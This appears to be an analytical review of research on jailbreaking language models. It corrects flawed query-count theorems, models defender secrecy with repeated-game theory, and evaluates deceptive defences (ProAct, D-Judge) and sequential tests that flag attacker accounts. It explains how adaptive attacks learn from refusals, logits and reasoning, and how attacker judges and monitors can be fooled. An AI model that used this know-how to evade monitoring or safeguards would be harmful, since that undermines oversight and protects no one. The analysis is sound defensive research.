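Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, brought these ideas to language models. They write *Z* for what the user observes after one query and *T* for the property the attacker cares about, such as whether the attempt succeeded. *I*(*Z*; *T*) is then the number of bits leaked per query. They claim that reducing the attacker's chance of failure to ε takes at least

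log₂(1/ε) / *I*(*Z*; *T*)

queries, and that an attacker can come close to this minimum.

Their experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini (which they label GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. There were three kinds of attack. Besides jailbreaks, they tried to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions, and to recover articles that a model had been trained to forget. They compared four disclosure settings, in which the attacker saw:

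- the answer alone;
- the answer and the model's written reasoning;
- the answer and its logits, the numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each next piece of text;
- the answer, the reasoning and the logits.

One of the three attack methods was fixed and repeatedly reworded the request without using the replies. The other two were adaptive. Every run stopped when the attack succeeded or after 2,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, so the same classifier determined both when the attack stopped and whether it counted.

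Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, and a slope of 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
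| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The adaptive slopes are very close to −1. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none differs from −1 at the 5 per cent significance level, but their table gives a *p*-value of 0.039 for one of the DeepSeek-R1 regressions. This slip matters little, since one such value among some twenty regressions would be unsurprising even if every true slope were −1.

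With only the answer visible, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The ordering is probably more reliable than the query counts. Runs were cut off at 2,000 queries, so averages near that cap may be too low. The paper also gives two different figures for the effect of showing both extra signals, roughly a factor of ten in its results section and a factor of ten to a hundred in its conclusion.

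According to the conclusion, showing reasoning or logits leaks about half a bit more per query than showing the answer alone. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to leakage, cutting it from 1,000 to 30 requires about 33 times the leakage. An extra half bit achieves that only if the plain answer leaks less than 0.02 bits. On these figures, each plain answer gives the attacker very little information, but about a thousand of them are enough for a successful attack.

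### The theorem does not hold as stated

Suppose the hidden property is a fair coin flip and every reply shows the result without error. Each query leaks one bit, so a single query identifies the property with certainty. But under the theorem, reducing the error to 0.1 per cent would take at least log₂(1000) ≈ 10 queries, and reducing it to one in a million would take at least 20. The example satisfies all of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is false.

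The supposed minimum also fails when the answers are noisy. If each answer is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the leakage is half a bit and the supposed minimum for 0.1 per cent error is about 20 queries. Gu and Xu give a procedure that needs only about five on average. It repeats the question and updates the odds after each answer until they meet that target. Even an attacker who has to fix the number of queries in advance can ask eleven times, take the majority answer, and be wrong only about once in 2,000 attempts.

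The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain if a guess is usually right. For a fair yes-or-no property and *N* queries that leak at most *I* bits each, it gives

*h*(ε) ≥ 1 − *N* · *I*, and so *N* ≥ (1 − *h*(ε)) / *I*.

As ε shrinks, the right-hand side rises towards a limit of 1/*I*. For the coin flip, this limit is one query, which is correct. Kaneko and Baldwin note that *h*(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that *N* · *I* must be at least log₂(1/ε). But substituting the larger quantity into the inequality only gives *N* · *I* ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε), which is weaker than the original inequality and trivially true whenever ε is below one half.

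A subtler problem with *I* is that the proof uses the largest leakage possible under the attacker's initial beliefs and assumes that no later query can leak more. But a query that reveals almost nothing at first can reveal a lot once the attacker has ruled out some possibilities. A safe bound has to use the channel's capacity, which is the most a query could leak under any beliefs.

The argument fares better when there are many possible answers. For *K* equally likely candidates, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

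*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*,

which is sound if *I* is the capacity. With a million candidates, one bit per query and 0.1 per cent error, it gives about 19 queries, and the true number is 20. They then point out that if *K* is large enough, this exceeds log₂(1/ε)/*I*. That is correct, but it replaces a good bound of 19 with a poor one of 10. With *K* = 2, the formula gives a negative number and rules out nothing. The printed theorem may therefore hold, loosely, for an attacker reconstructing a long hidden text, but not for the yes-or-no success flag that they use for jailbreaks.

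Kaneko and Baldwin also try to prove that an attacker can reach the minimum. Their attacker uses a sequential test, adding up the evidence from each reply until the total is convincing either way. How fast the total grows depends on a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per reply in favour of the truth. Each of the two possible truths has its own divergence, and the proof wrongly equates the average of the two with the mutual information. When answers are wrong 11 per cent of the time, that average is 2.35 bits, but the mutual information is 0.5 bits and could never exceed one bit for a yes-or-no property. The mismatch is worse for noiseless answers, because the divergences are then infinite.

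This error matters less than the first. When both possibilities are equally likely, each divergence is at least twice the mutual information, so the sequential test still finishes within about log₂(1/ε)/*I* queries, and often much sooner. The formula therefore gives roughly the maximum number of queries such an attacker needs, but Kaneko and Baldwin present it as the minimum for any attacker. They suggest that defenders use it to turn rate limits into safety margins, but an attacker could succeed with fewer queries than those margins assume.

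The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS 2025 contains the same theorem and the same steps. *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack for extracting private information from language models, reuses the formula to measure how many bits the attack gets per query. Those figures have the same problem, because the rate at which an attacker's error falls doesn't equal the mutual information.

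### Finding an input that works

The theorem is about identifying a hidden property that stays the same across queries, whereas a jailbreaker wants to find a prompt that turns the success flag to "success". Kaneko and Baldwin define this flag as a function of each reply, so it can change with every prompt.

The two problems can differ greatly in difficulty. In the original million-candidate example they are the same, because only one prompt works. If each candidate instead has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tries them in any order finds one after about 100 tries on average, even if they learn nothing from the failures. Identifying which candidates work would take about 81,000 bits of information, and so at least about 81,000 yes-or-no answers on average. Conversely, an attacker might know a monitor's rule perfectly and still have no jailbreak, because nothing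 that passes the rule is useful.

Blind guessing also behaves differently from what Kaneko and Baldwin suggest. They argue that if the replies leak almost nothing, the cost of an attack grows in proportion to 1/ε, and that even a small leak reduces this to log(1/ε). But if each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the attacker needs

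*N* = ln(1/ε) / −ln(1 − *q*)

attempts. At *q* = 2 per cent, that is 228 attempts for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success and 342 for 99.9 per cent. The cost is already logarithmic with no learning at all. Feedback helps by raising *q* from one attempt to the next.

The measurements don't depend on the theorem, and they can still help a defender decide what to show users. Adaptive attacks on these seven models took far fewer queries when the attacker could see logits or reasoning. The fixed attack gained little from these extra signals, as expected, because it doesn't read them. But the line Kaneko and Baldwin plot as the theoretical minimum isn't actually a minimum, so an attack close to it could still be far from the best possible.

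The leakage estimates are harder to interpret. If the success flag is computed from the reply and the attacker sees the reply, then the reply already determines the flag, and logits and reasoning can't add information about it. Yet the estimates rose when the attacker could also see the logits and reasoning. The estimation method may be the reason. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network to detect the connection between what the attacker sees and whether the attempt succeeded. This gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and more text may make the connection easier to detect. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, acknowledges that the estimates are approximations.

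The inverse relationship could also come partly from how leakage is defined. Faster attacks succeed on a larger share of their queries. A flag that shows success once in 1,000 queries has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, and one that shows success once in 30 has about 0.2, so speed alone raises the maximum possible leakage. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should also apply to the fixed attack, where the relationship largely disappears.

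A cleaner test would estimate how much one reply reveals about which prompt will work next, since an adaptive attacker uses that information. It would also have to use the same attack in every disclosure setting, so that only what the attacker was allowed to see could change the estimate.

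## What the defender gains by withholding, delaying or falsifying the signal

If an adaptive attacker learns from replies, the defender can try to make them less informative. It can word every refusal the same way, round any score it shows, delay a ban, or return false information.

In a zero-sum game, withholding information from the attacker never hurts the defender, because an attacker who has extra information can ignore it and do at least as well as before. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) applies the same reasoning to messages sent before play begins, which can only help the player who receives them. The rule can fail in non-zero-sum games, where a player who knows more may do worse if others adjust to that knowledge. A defender that also has honest users is in a non-zero-sum game, so the rule covers only its contest with attackers.

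Even in that contest, a secret is hard to keep, since acting on it gives some of it away.

### A secret that loses its value when used

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and a coding assistant, and each day it can scan the conversations on one of them. Its classifier works on only one product, and only the company knows which. An attacker picks one product to use each day. If the attacker picks the product where the classifier works and the company scans it that day, the company gains 1 and the attacker loses 1. Scanning slows a product down, so the attacker finds out which one was scanned, but not whether the scan succeeded, because the company records successes only in a private log.

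| | Classifier works on chatbot; attacker on chatbot | Classifier works on chatbot; attacker on assistant | Classifier works on assistant; attacker on chatbot | Classifier works on assistant; attacker on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company scans chatbot** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Company scans assistant** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs are from an example by Aumann and Maschler, who founded the theory of repeated games in which one player knows something the other doesn't. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) describes this example and two others.

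Suppose the attacker initially thinks the classifier is equally likely to work on either product. If the company always scans the right one, it has a 1/2 chance of detecting the attacker on the first day. The attacker then knows where the classifier works and uses the other product afterwards, so the company averages 1/(2*N*) detections per day over *N* days, which falls towards 0 as *N* grows. If the company instead ignores what it knows and chooses a product by coin toss each day, it scans the right product half the time and finds the attacker there half of those times. Its average is then 1/4, however large *N* is.

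In a short game the company can gain by hiding its secret at first and using it later. If it tosses a coin on the first of two days and uses the secret on the second, it gets 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 in total, compared with 1/2 if it uses the secret from the start.

Keeping the log private matters as much as tossing the coin. If the attacker learned of every detection, they could stay on the chatbot until the first one and then move to the assistant for good. The company would detect them at most once if the classifier worked on the chatbot, and never if it worked on the assistant. Its expected number of detections would be at most 1/2, however long the game lasted. A company whose chatbot refuses whenever the monitor detects something is in this weaker position, because the attacker can see the refusal.

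### How much to reveal

The attacker assigns probability *p* to the classifier working on the chatbot. If the company never uses its knowledge, its average payoff is *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at *p* = 1/2.

The company could also give away part of the secret. Suppose that on the first day it scans the right product with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4. An attacker who knows this rule puts *p* at 3/4 after seeing a scan of the chatbot and at 1/4 after a scan of the assistant. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) calls this splitting the belief. The company can spread the attacker's beliefs apart, but their average stays equal to the old belief. In this game, splitting hurts the company in the long run because *u* is only 3/16 at both 1/4 and 3/4.

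Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is the concavification of *u*, written Cav *u*, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph is like a string pulled tight over the graph of *u*. The informed player should reveal nothing where the string lies on the graph, and should split the other player's belief between the two points where the string touches when it runs above the graph. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) states the theorem for games in which the players see only partial signals of each other's moves.

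In Aumann and Maschler's second example, every 1 in the table becomes −1. For instance, one of the company's two products might have a flaw. The company can keep only one product open each day, and it loses 1 if the attacker tries the flawed one while it is open. A company that ignores its knowledge loses 1/4 a day on average. A company that always closes the flawed product loses nothing, even though its choice tells the attacker which one it is. Here *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), a curve that dips in the middle, and Cav *u* is 0 everywhere. The company gains from using its knowledge rather than from the attacker learning it, and the leak does no harm in this case.

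In a third example, the informed player does best by revealing the state only some of the time. Its payoffs are [[1, 0], [0, 2]] in a good state and [[−2, 0], [0, −1]] in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Hiding the state completely gives an average of 0. Revealing it completely gives 2/3 in the good state and −2/3 in the bad one, which also averages 0. The best policy is to reveal the good state half of the times it occurs and never to reveal the bad one. A quarter of the time, the other player then becomes certain that the state is good, and the informed player gets 2/3. Otherwise the other player assigns the good state a probability of 1/3, and the informed player still gets 0. The average is 1/6. A company with strong safeguards might similarly gain by demonstrating them only occasionally.

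These results assume that the secret state never changes. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) lets it change between rounds. If the state is redrawn at random every round, the informed player can always use what it knows and wins half the rounds, because its past behaviour reveals nothing about the current state. In the scanning game, a company that could reassign its classifier at random each day would double its average from 1/4 to 1/2. When the state changes more slowly, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the best policy alternates between hiding and revealing phases, since the attacker's knowledge goes out of date during the hiding phases.

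The theory also assumes that the uninformed player knows the other player's strategy and updates correctly, so a false signal can't make the uninformed player more optimistic on average. A defence that depends on fooling the attacker can therefore work only if the attacker doesn't know the defender's strategy or doesn't update correctly.

### Uniform refusals and coarse scores

Refusals can differ in wording, length or speed depending on which safeguard produced them. If three safeguards are equally likely to have produced a refusal, an attacker who can tell them apart learns log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, from each one. The defender can withhold this information by making refusals uniform, with almost no downside, but the attacker still learns that the attempt failed.

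Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that seeing refusals helps attackers a good deal. They looked at 100 successful attacks on an input filter by PAIR, a program that revises its prompt after each reply. Twelve had succeeded by the first step, 26 by the second, 36 by the third, 80 by the fourth and all 100 by the fifth. The final figure doesn't measure PAIR's success rate, because the sample contains only attacks that succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the expected number of successes would never rise from one step to the next, so the first step would be expected to have at least 20. It had 12, and the fourth had 44. Later attempts do seem to have been better, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the refusals, because it had no comparison with an attacker who couldn't read them.

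If the defender has to show a score, it can make the score coarse. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a way to do this in *The Ladder*, for machine-learning competitions with a public leaderboard that shows how well each entry predicts hidden test answers. A competitor can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the subject by submitting random guesses, keeping the ones that happen to score above half, and combining them by majority vote. The Ladder mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's error then grows very slowly with the number of entries, as a power of the logarithm of that number.

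Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and someone submits 1,000 entries. If each entry's own score is shown, the replies can carry up to 3,459 bits in total. If only the best score so far is shown, the displayed number can rise at most ten times, so the 1,000 replies can carry no more than about 78 bits.

The Ladder would protect a monitor less well than it protects a leaderboard. It keeps the announced score accurate, but a jailbreaker mainly wants to know which attempt came closest, and the announcement of a new best reveals that. The attacker's judge can also compute its own score from the reply, whatever the defender displays. The Ladder therefore suits defenders who want to publish scores anyway, such as those running an open testing programme. Most chatbots show no score at all, which reveals even less than the Ladder does.

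### Delayed consequences

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that partners can sometimes do better if they learn their results late. In Wolitzky's partnership, a project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both partners work and 0.6 if one shirks, and the shirker gains 1. The best average payoff was about 1.67 for each partner.

Now suppose the partners learn the results of two projects at a time and punish only if both have failed. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if both partners work, and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if one of them shirks once. Shirking once raises the chance of punishment by 0.03, so the punishment must take away 1/0.03, or about 33, to outweigh the gain of 1. Honest partners then lose 0.01 × 33 = 1/3 to bad luck every two projects, where before they lost 1/3 on every project. Their average payoff rises to about 1.83.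 The delay is essential because a partner who saw the first project succeed would know that the second could not bring a punishment, and would shirk. The partners also have to be more patient, because a rarer punishment has to be harsher.

Both partners gain from knowing less, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. With chatbots, too, people who don't know whether they have already been flagged can't adjust their behaviour accordingly.

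A delay also hides which attempt led to the penalty. Valve, the company behind Steam, has long banned cheaters some time after detecting them, which makes it harder for the makers of cheating software to tell how it was detected. Suppose an attacker tries 16 different approaches in a week, and one of them triggers the monitor. An immediate ban reveals which one, but a ban at the end of the week leaves all 16 possible, so the attacker still needs four bits of information to identify it. An attacker with several accounts could get that information faster, so the benefit of delay depends on how much a new account costs.

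Delaying a ban gives the attacker time to make more attempts. An attacker with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one jailbreak in five attempts, compared with the 64 per cent calculated earlier for 50. In a video game, a few more weeks of cheating spoil some matches, but a ban can't take back dangerous text that a chatbot has already released. The defender can block flagged replies at once and delay only the ban, but then the attacker can still learn from every refusal.

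### The game with a misled attacker

The most ambitious option is to give the attacker a misleading signal. Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025) model this as a game in *Concealment of Intent*. The attacker has an intent *i*, drawn with probability *p*(*i*), and chooses one of |*S*| "skills", ways of presenting a request that make its purpose harder to see. The defender divides a total budget *c* of detection accuracy among all pairs of intent and skill, with at most 1 for each pair. The attacker's payoff *J* is the probability of getting past the defender.

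For each intent, the attacker uses the skill that the defender detects least well. The defender's best answer is to cover all the skills for an intent equally. Wu and colleagues give the value of this game as

*J*\* = 1 − (*c*/|*S*|) · Σ *p*(*i*)².

The formula is wrong unless all intents are equally likely. The proof has the defender divide its budget among intents in proportion to their probabilities. But each unit of budget spent on an intent reduces *J* in proportion to *p*(*i*), so the defender does best by spending all of it on the most likely one. The correct value is

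*J*\* = 1 − (*c*/|*S*|) · max *p*(*i*),

provided that *c* is no larger than |*S*|. With ten skills, a budget of 5, and two intents with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the first formula gives 0.66 and the second 0.60.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected formula. This preprint lists all three *Concealment of Intent* authors, reprints that paper's main results tables and proves revised versions of its theorems. The preprint's abstract is almost identical to that of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, a paper at ICML 2026. The ICML paper is therefore almost certainly a later version of *Concealment of Intent*.

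The attacker's advantage in both versions comes from the number of ways to combine skills. Ten skills give 10 ways to disguise a request with one skill, 45 with two and 120 with three. With a single intent and a budget of 5, the attacker's chance of getting through rises from 0.50 to 0.89 to 0.96. The experiments show a smaller effect in the same direction. On GPT-3.5, the share of attempts that passed the filter and gave at least slightly helpful output was 0.20 with two skills to choose from, 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten. Combining two skills at a time raised it to 0.50.

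The number of disguises has this effect only if learning to detect one disguise doesn't help with any other. The 2026 version adds a matrix for how much defensive effort carries over between skills, and describes the case with no carry-over as conservative. At the opposite extreme, where effort on one disguise works equally well against all the others, a budget of 1 is enough to protect completely against one intent, however many disguises there are. Real safety training must fall somewhere between these extremes, but the theory doesn't determine where.

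The defence is to mislead the attacker about where the weak points are. The defender might accept a malicious request and return something harmless and useless, so that a well-guarded combination looks unguarded. The attacker then concentrates on the decoy, and the defender only has to guard one combination per intent. With the intents ordered from most to least likely, the value for a whole-number budget *c* becomes

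*J*\*ᴹ = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_c).

By the theorem, *J*\*ᴹ ≤ *J*\*, where *J* is the attacker's payoff, so a misled attacker never does better than one who knows the truth. With ten skills, intents at 0.8 and 0.2 and a budget of 1, the attacker's chance falls from 0.92 to 0.20.

That comparison assumes the deception works. Wu and colleagues call the result an equilibrium, but the attacker could gain by changing strategy. Every combination other than the decoy is unguarded, so an attacker who recognised the decoy would succeed every time. In this example, the defender's loss is 0.20 against an attacker who is fooled and 1 against one who isn't, compared with 0.92 for defending honestly. If a share β of attackers are fooled, the average loss is 1 − 0.8β, so the decoy is better than honest defence if more than a tenth of them are. The threshold is low because honest defence achieves so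 little in this model. A defender whose training carried over well between disguises would give up more by using a decoy.

In *Concealment of Intent*, Wu and colleagues forced the attacker to use the combinations that the target model had defended best in an earlier stage. This cut the share of successful attempts by 40.4 per cent on GPT-4, 52.4 per cent on Vicuna, 68.0 per cent on Llama 2 and 71.1 per cent on GPT-3.5. They describe these figures as a lower bound, since a real defender could also strengthen the decoys. But the experiment didn't test whether an attacker would be fooled, so the figures are for a deception that always works.

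### ProAct: replacing refusals with fake successes

Zhao and colleagues built ProAct, a system that has to fool the attacker's judge. It steps in when the target model refuses a request. One model detects the refusal and summarises the topic. A second model, which sees only the summary, writes a reply that looks like the forbidden output but contains nothing useful, such as a string of meaningless symbols presented as encoded instructions. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge and sends the fake back for revision until it passes or reaches the revision limit. The aim is for the attacker's real judge to accept the fake too, so that the attacker records a success and stops.

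Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on all 96 combinations of six target models, four automated attacks and four sets of harmful goals. With ProAct, the attack success rate (the share of harmful goals achieved) was below 5 per cent in 48 combinations, though some had been that low without it. The results varied widely against X-Teaming, an attack that uses several turns of conversation. On one set of goals, ProAct cut the rate from 77 to 13 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 99 to 64 per cent on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. On another set, it cut the rate from 79 to 69 per cent on Llama 3 8B. ProAct relies on something else to detect the attack, so it does little for a model that rarely refuses.

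Adding a filter on the model's output gives ProAct more detections to act on. On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter alone held X-Teaming's success rate to between 8 and 26 per cent, and the two together held it to between 0 and 2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary filter has to catch every attempt in a long attack, while a filter that triggers a convincing fake may need to catch only one. But the filter and ProAct together still left DAGR, another of the attacks, with success rates of 30 to 41 per cent.

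It isn't clear who graded these attempts. Zhao and colleagues took the success rates from the reports of the attack programs, whose judges ProAct is designed to fool. Those reports should count each successful deception as a jailbreak, so the reported rate should rise as ProAct works better. The rates fell, so someone must have separated the false successes from the real ones, but the paper gives no rule for doing so. It reports that, on one set of goals, an average of 69 per cent of successful defences occurred because a judge accepted a fake jailbreak and stopped the attack.

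### D-Judge: changing how harmful a reply looks

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites every reply before it goes out so that it sounds more harmful than it is, without changing its meaning. Many automated attacks score each reply for progress towards the harmful goal, keep revising the prompt until a reply beats the best score so far, and stop when one reaches the maximum. The rewriting leads the attacker's judge to give harmless replies high scores, so the attacker either stops too early or bases the next prompt on a reply that made no progress.

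The rewriter is a small model with four billion parameters. Gong and colleagues trained it on pairs of replies that meant the same but received different harmfulness scores from a safety classifier. It first learned to turn the lower-scoring reply into the higher-scoring one, then to prefer the highest-scoring of several equivalent versions. A separate check tests whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

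The main test, which included ProAct, used GPT-4o as the target model and 159 harmful goals. The figures are the percentage of goals achieved.

| Attack | No defence | ProAct | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8 | 72.9 | 12.0 |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5 | 43.4 | 6.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1 | 34.2 | 2.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| X-Teaming | 73.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | 58.3 | 42.4 | 8.6 |

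The classifier QwenGuard, the best of the ordinary safeguards compared, lowered the average to 40.4 per cent. ProAct was little better than no defence against two of the five attacks, a weaker result than most in its own paper.

Gong and colleagues applied the usual success check to the target model's original draft at the point where the attack ended. They used the draft because D-Judge could also have fooled a judge that read the rewritten replies. An attacker who stopped at a harmless draft therefore counts as having failed, whatever the attacker believed.

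The size of the effect depends on the attacker's judge. With a four-point scoring scale, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6 to 6.4 per cent when the judge was GPT-4o, from 59.8 to 25.3 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 65.2 to 34.8 per cent with GPT-5.4. D-Judge tries to leave a response's meaning unchanged, and an ideal judge would score only the meaning, so the defence relies entirely on judges' mistakes. It may become less effective as judges improve, although three judges are too few to establish a trend.

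### When the attacker expects deception

Gong and colleagues tried two changes to X-Teaming that a suspicious attacker might make. In the first, they told the judge that the replies might have been rewritten and asked it to be stricter. D-Judge still reduced attack success from 72.2 to 17.0 per cent, almost exactly as before. In the second, the attacker kept going after the judge gave the maximum score, and success fell from 73.0 to 30.8 per cent instead of to 17.0. Early stopping therefore accounts for about a quarter of the original reduction, and misdirected revision probably accounts for most of the rest. The 30.8 per cent figure may slightly understate the attack's success, because an attacker who doesn't stop could receive a harmful reply midway and still end on a harmless one.

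Telling a judge about the rewriting is a mild test, because the judge had no examples of rewritten replies to learn from and no way to check whether a reply was useful. A harder test would let the attacker train a judge against a copy of D-Judge. ProAct's results are open to the same doubt. Judges based on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 gave its fake replies average scores of 4.80 and 4.52 out of 5, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who expected fakes.

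Convincing fakes make more work even for an attacker who knows how common they are. Suppose that, out of every 100 replies, 2 are real jailbreaks, 30 are convincing fakes and 68 are refusals. The attacker will put the chance that an apparent success is real at 2/32, or about 6 per cent, and won't be misled into stopping at the first one. But the 2 real jailbreaks are still hidden among 32 candidates, so the attacker has to check about 16 replies for each real one.

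How much a false signal helps the defender depends on how hard the output is to check. Someone who asked for a program can run it and find out in seconds whether it works, but someone who asked for instructions for a difficult physical process might need weeks, materials and expertise, and a wrong answer could be dangerous to try. False signals should therefore stay useful longest where results are hard to verify. An honest evaluator also has the most trouble telling a real jailbreak from a fake in those cases.

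The defender can also vary the direction of the falsehood. Gong and colleagues trained a second version of D-Judge that makes replies seem less harmful than they are. With this version, X-Teaming's success rate fell to 34.8 per cent, and the average number of revisions per attack rose from 7.56 to 10.44. They suggest alternating between the two versions, which would replace a consistent bias with noise. An attacker who discovers a consistent bias can correct for it, but noise hinders even an attacker who knows exactly how the defender adds it.

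Withholding, delaying or falsifying the signal has no effect on an attacker who doesn't need it. Gong and colleagues expect D-Judge to fail against prompts that someone has already perfected on another model.

### Who else receives the false signal

A defender can't send false signals only to attackers, because it doesn't know who they are. If 100 of 100,000 users are malicious, and the target model refuses half of them and wrongly refuses 1% of honest users, then replacing every refusal with a fake response would deceive 50 attackers and 999 honest users.

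Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct does not affect usefulness, because scores on an instruction-following test were identical with and without it. But that test consists of harmless tasks, such as keeping to a word limit, which a model has little reason to refuse, so it could hardly have detected any harm to people whom the model refuses by mistake. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose and is refused will look it up elsewhere. If she instead gets a confident fake answer, she may waste time on it or, worse, believe it.

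D-Judge rewrites the replies sent to every user. On the same kind of instruction-following test, this barely lowered the score, but the average score on a broader conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and the writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. Gong and colleagues note that a language model grades the broader test, so the rewriting may be distorting that grader's scores as well. Rewriting would also add about four seconds to a reply of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), at 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 tries per reply.

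The rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and words such as "may" and "might", and to turn the reply into direct commands. In medical or legal advice, those words are part of the meaning. Losing them is the most worrying drawback, and the scores may not capture it. The check for equivalent meaning should catch some of these losses, but nobody has measured how many it misses on questions where they matter.

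Secrecy also makes decisions harder to appeal. To contest a decision, users need to know that it was made and roughly why. A uniform refusal at least shows them that a decision was made, so they can rephrase or complain. A user who gets a convincing fake response doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and one whose ban arrives three weeks late may not remember the conversation that caused it. The defender could give reasons only to people who appeal, and have a person review each case. But attackers can appeal too, and any explanation detailed enough to help an honest user will also reveal something about the monitor.

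Falsified signals would also cause problems for outside researchers, many of whom measure a chatbot's safety by running automated attacks and counting successes with a judge. ProAct's fakes and D-Judge's exaggerations would both raise that count, so a well-protected system could look worse than an unprotected one. A red-teamer paid per flaw might report dozens of jailbreaks that never happened, and the defender would have to pay someone to sort them out. The defender could give authorised testers the original drafts and true verdicts after each test, but it would have to decide whom to trust, and researchers without that access would have no reliable way to check its claims.

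## What accumulated scores tell the defender

A defender can keep every score and add them up, whatever it shows its users. A single score is usually weak evidence. Suppose a monitor flags 2 per cent of a benign user's messages and 20 per cent of an attacker's, and one account in 10,000 is malicious. One flag raises the probability that an account is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. A defender who closed accounts at the first flag would lose most of its regular users, since a benign user who sends 50 messages has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

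Several flags close together are much stronger evidence, so the defender needs a rule for deciding when there are enough of them.

### The sequential probability ratio test

A message's likelihood ratio is the probability of that result from an attacker divided by its probability from a benign user. Here it is 0.20/0.02 = 10 for a flag and 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 for a clean message. If messages are independent once the type of user is fixed, the defender can multiply these ratios together or, more conveniently, add their logarithms. A flag adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the total and a clean message subtracts 0.20, so after *n* messages with *k* flags the total is

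*S* = 2.30*k* − 0.20(*n* − *k*).

One flag outweighs about 11 clean messages.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, checks the total after every observation. The defender raises an alarm on the account if the total passes an upper threshold, clears the account if it falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise waits for the next message.

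The thresholds follow from the error rates the defender will accept. Let α be the chance of an alarm on a benign account and β the chance of clearing an attacker. Suppose an alarm requires a likelihood ratio of at least *A*. Every history that sets off the alarm is then at least *A* times as likely to come from an attacker as from a benign user. Adding up all those histories gives 1 − β ≥ *A* · α, so the defender can keep false alarms near the target by choosing

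*A* = (1 − β)/α.

For a false-alarm target (α) of 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate (β) of 10 per cent, the upper threshold is ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 9,000 ≈ 9.1 and the lower threshold is ln(β/(1 − α)) ≈ −2.3. Four flags in a row are enough for an alarm, and twelve clean messages in a row clear the account. The first twelve messages are all clean for 78 per cent of benign users and 7 per cent of attackers.

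On average, an attacker's message raises the total by 0.20 × 2.303 − 0.80 × 0.203 ≈ 0.298, and a benign user's lowers it by about 0.153. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) uses Wald's identity to convert such an average into a waiting time. The identity states that the average total at stopping equals the average step times the average number of steps. If the defender never clears anyone early, an attacker sets off the alarm after about 9.1/0.298 ≈ 31 messages on average. The true figure is a few messages higher because the last flag usually carries the total past the threshold.

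Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. Even so, an attacker with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has an almost even chance of a jailbreak in the 31 messages before the alarm.

### How many of the suspects are attackers

In the example, one of 10,000 accounts is malicious, and the test flags it with probability 0.9. The test also flags one benign account in 10,000 on average, or about one of the 9,999 here. The malicious share of the flagged accounts is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 1.0), or about 47 per cent, so more than half of the flagged accounts are benign despite the low false-positive rate.

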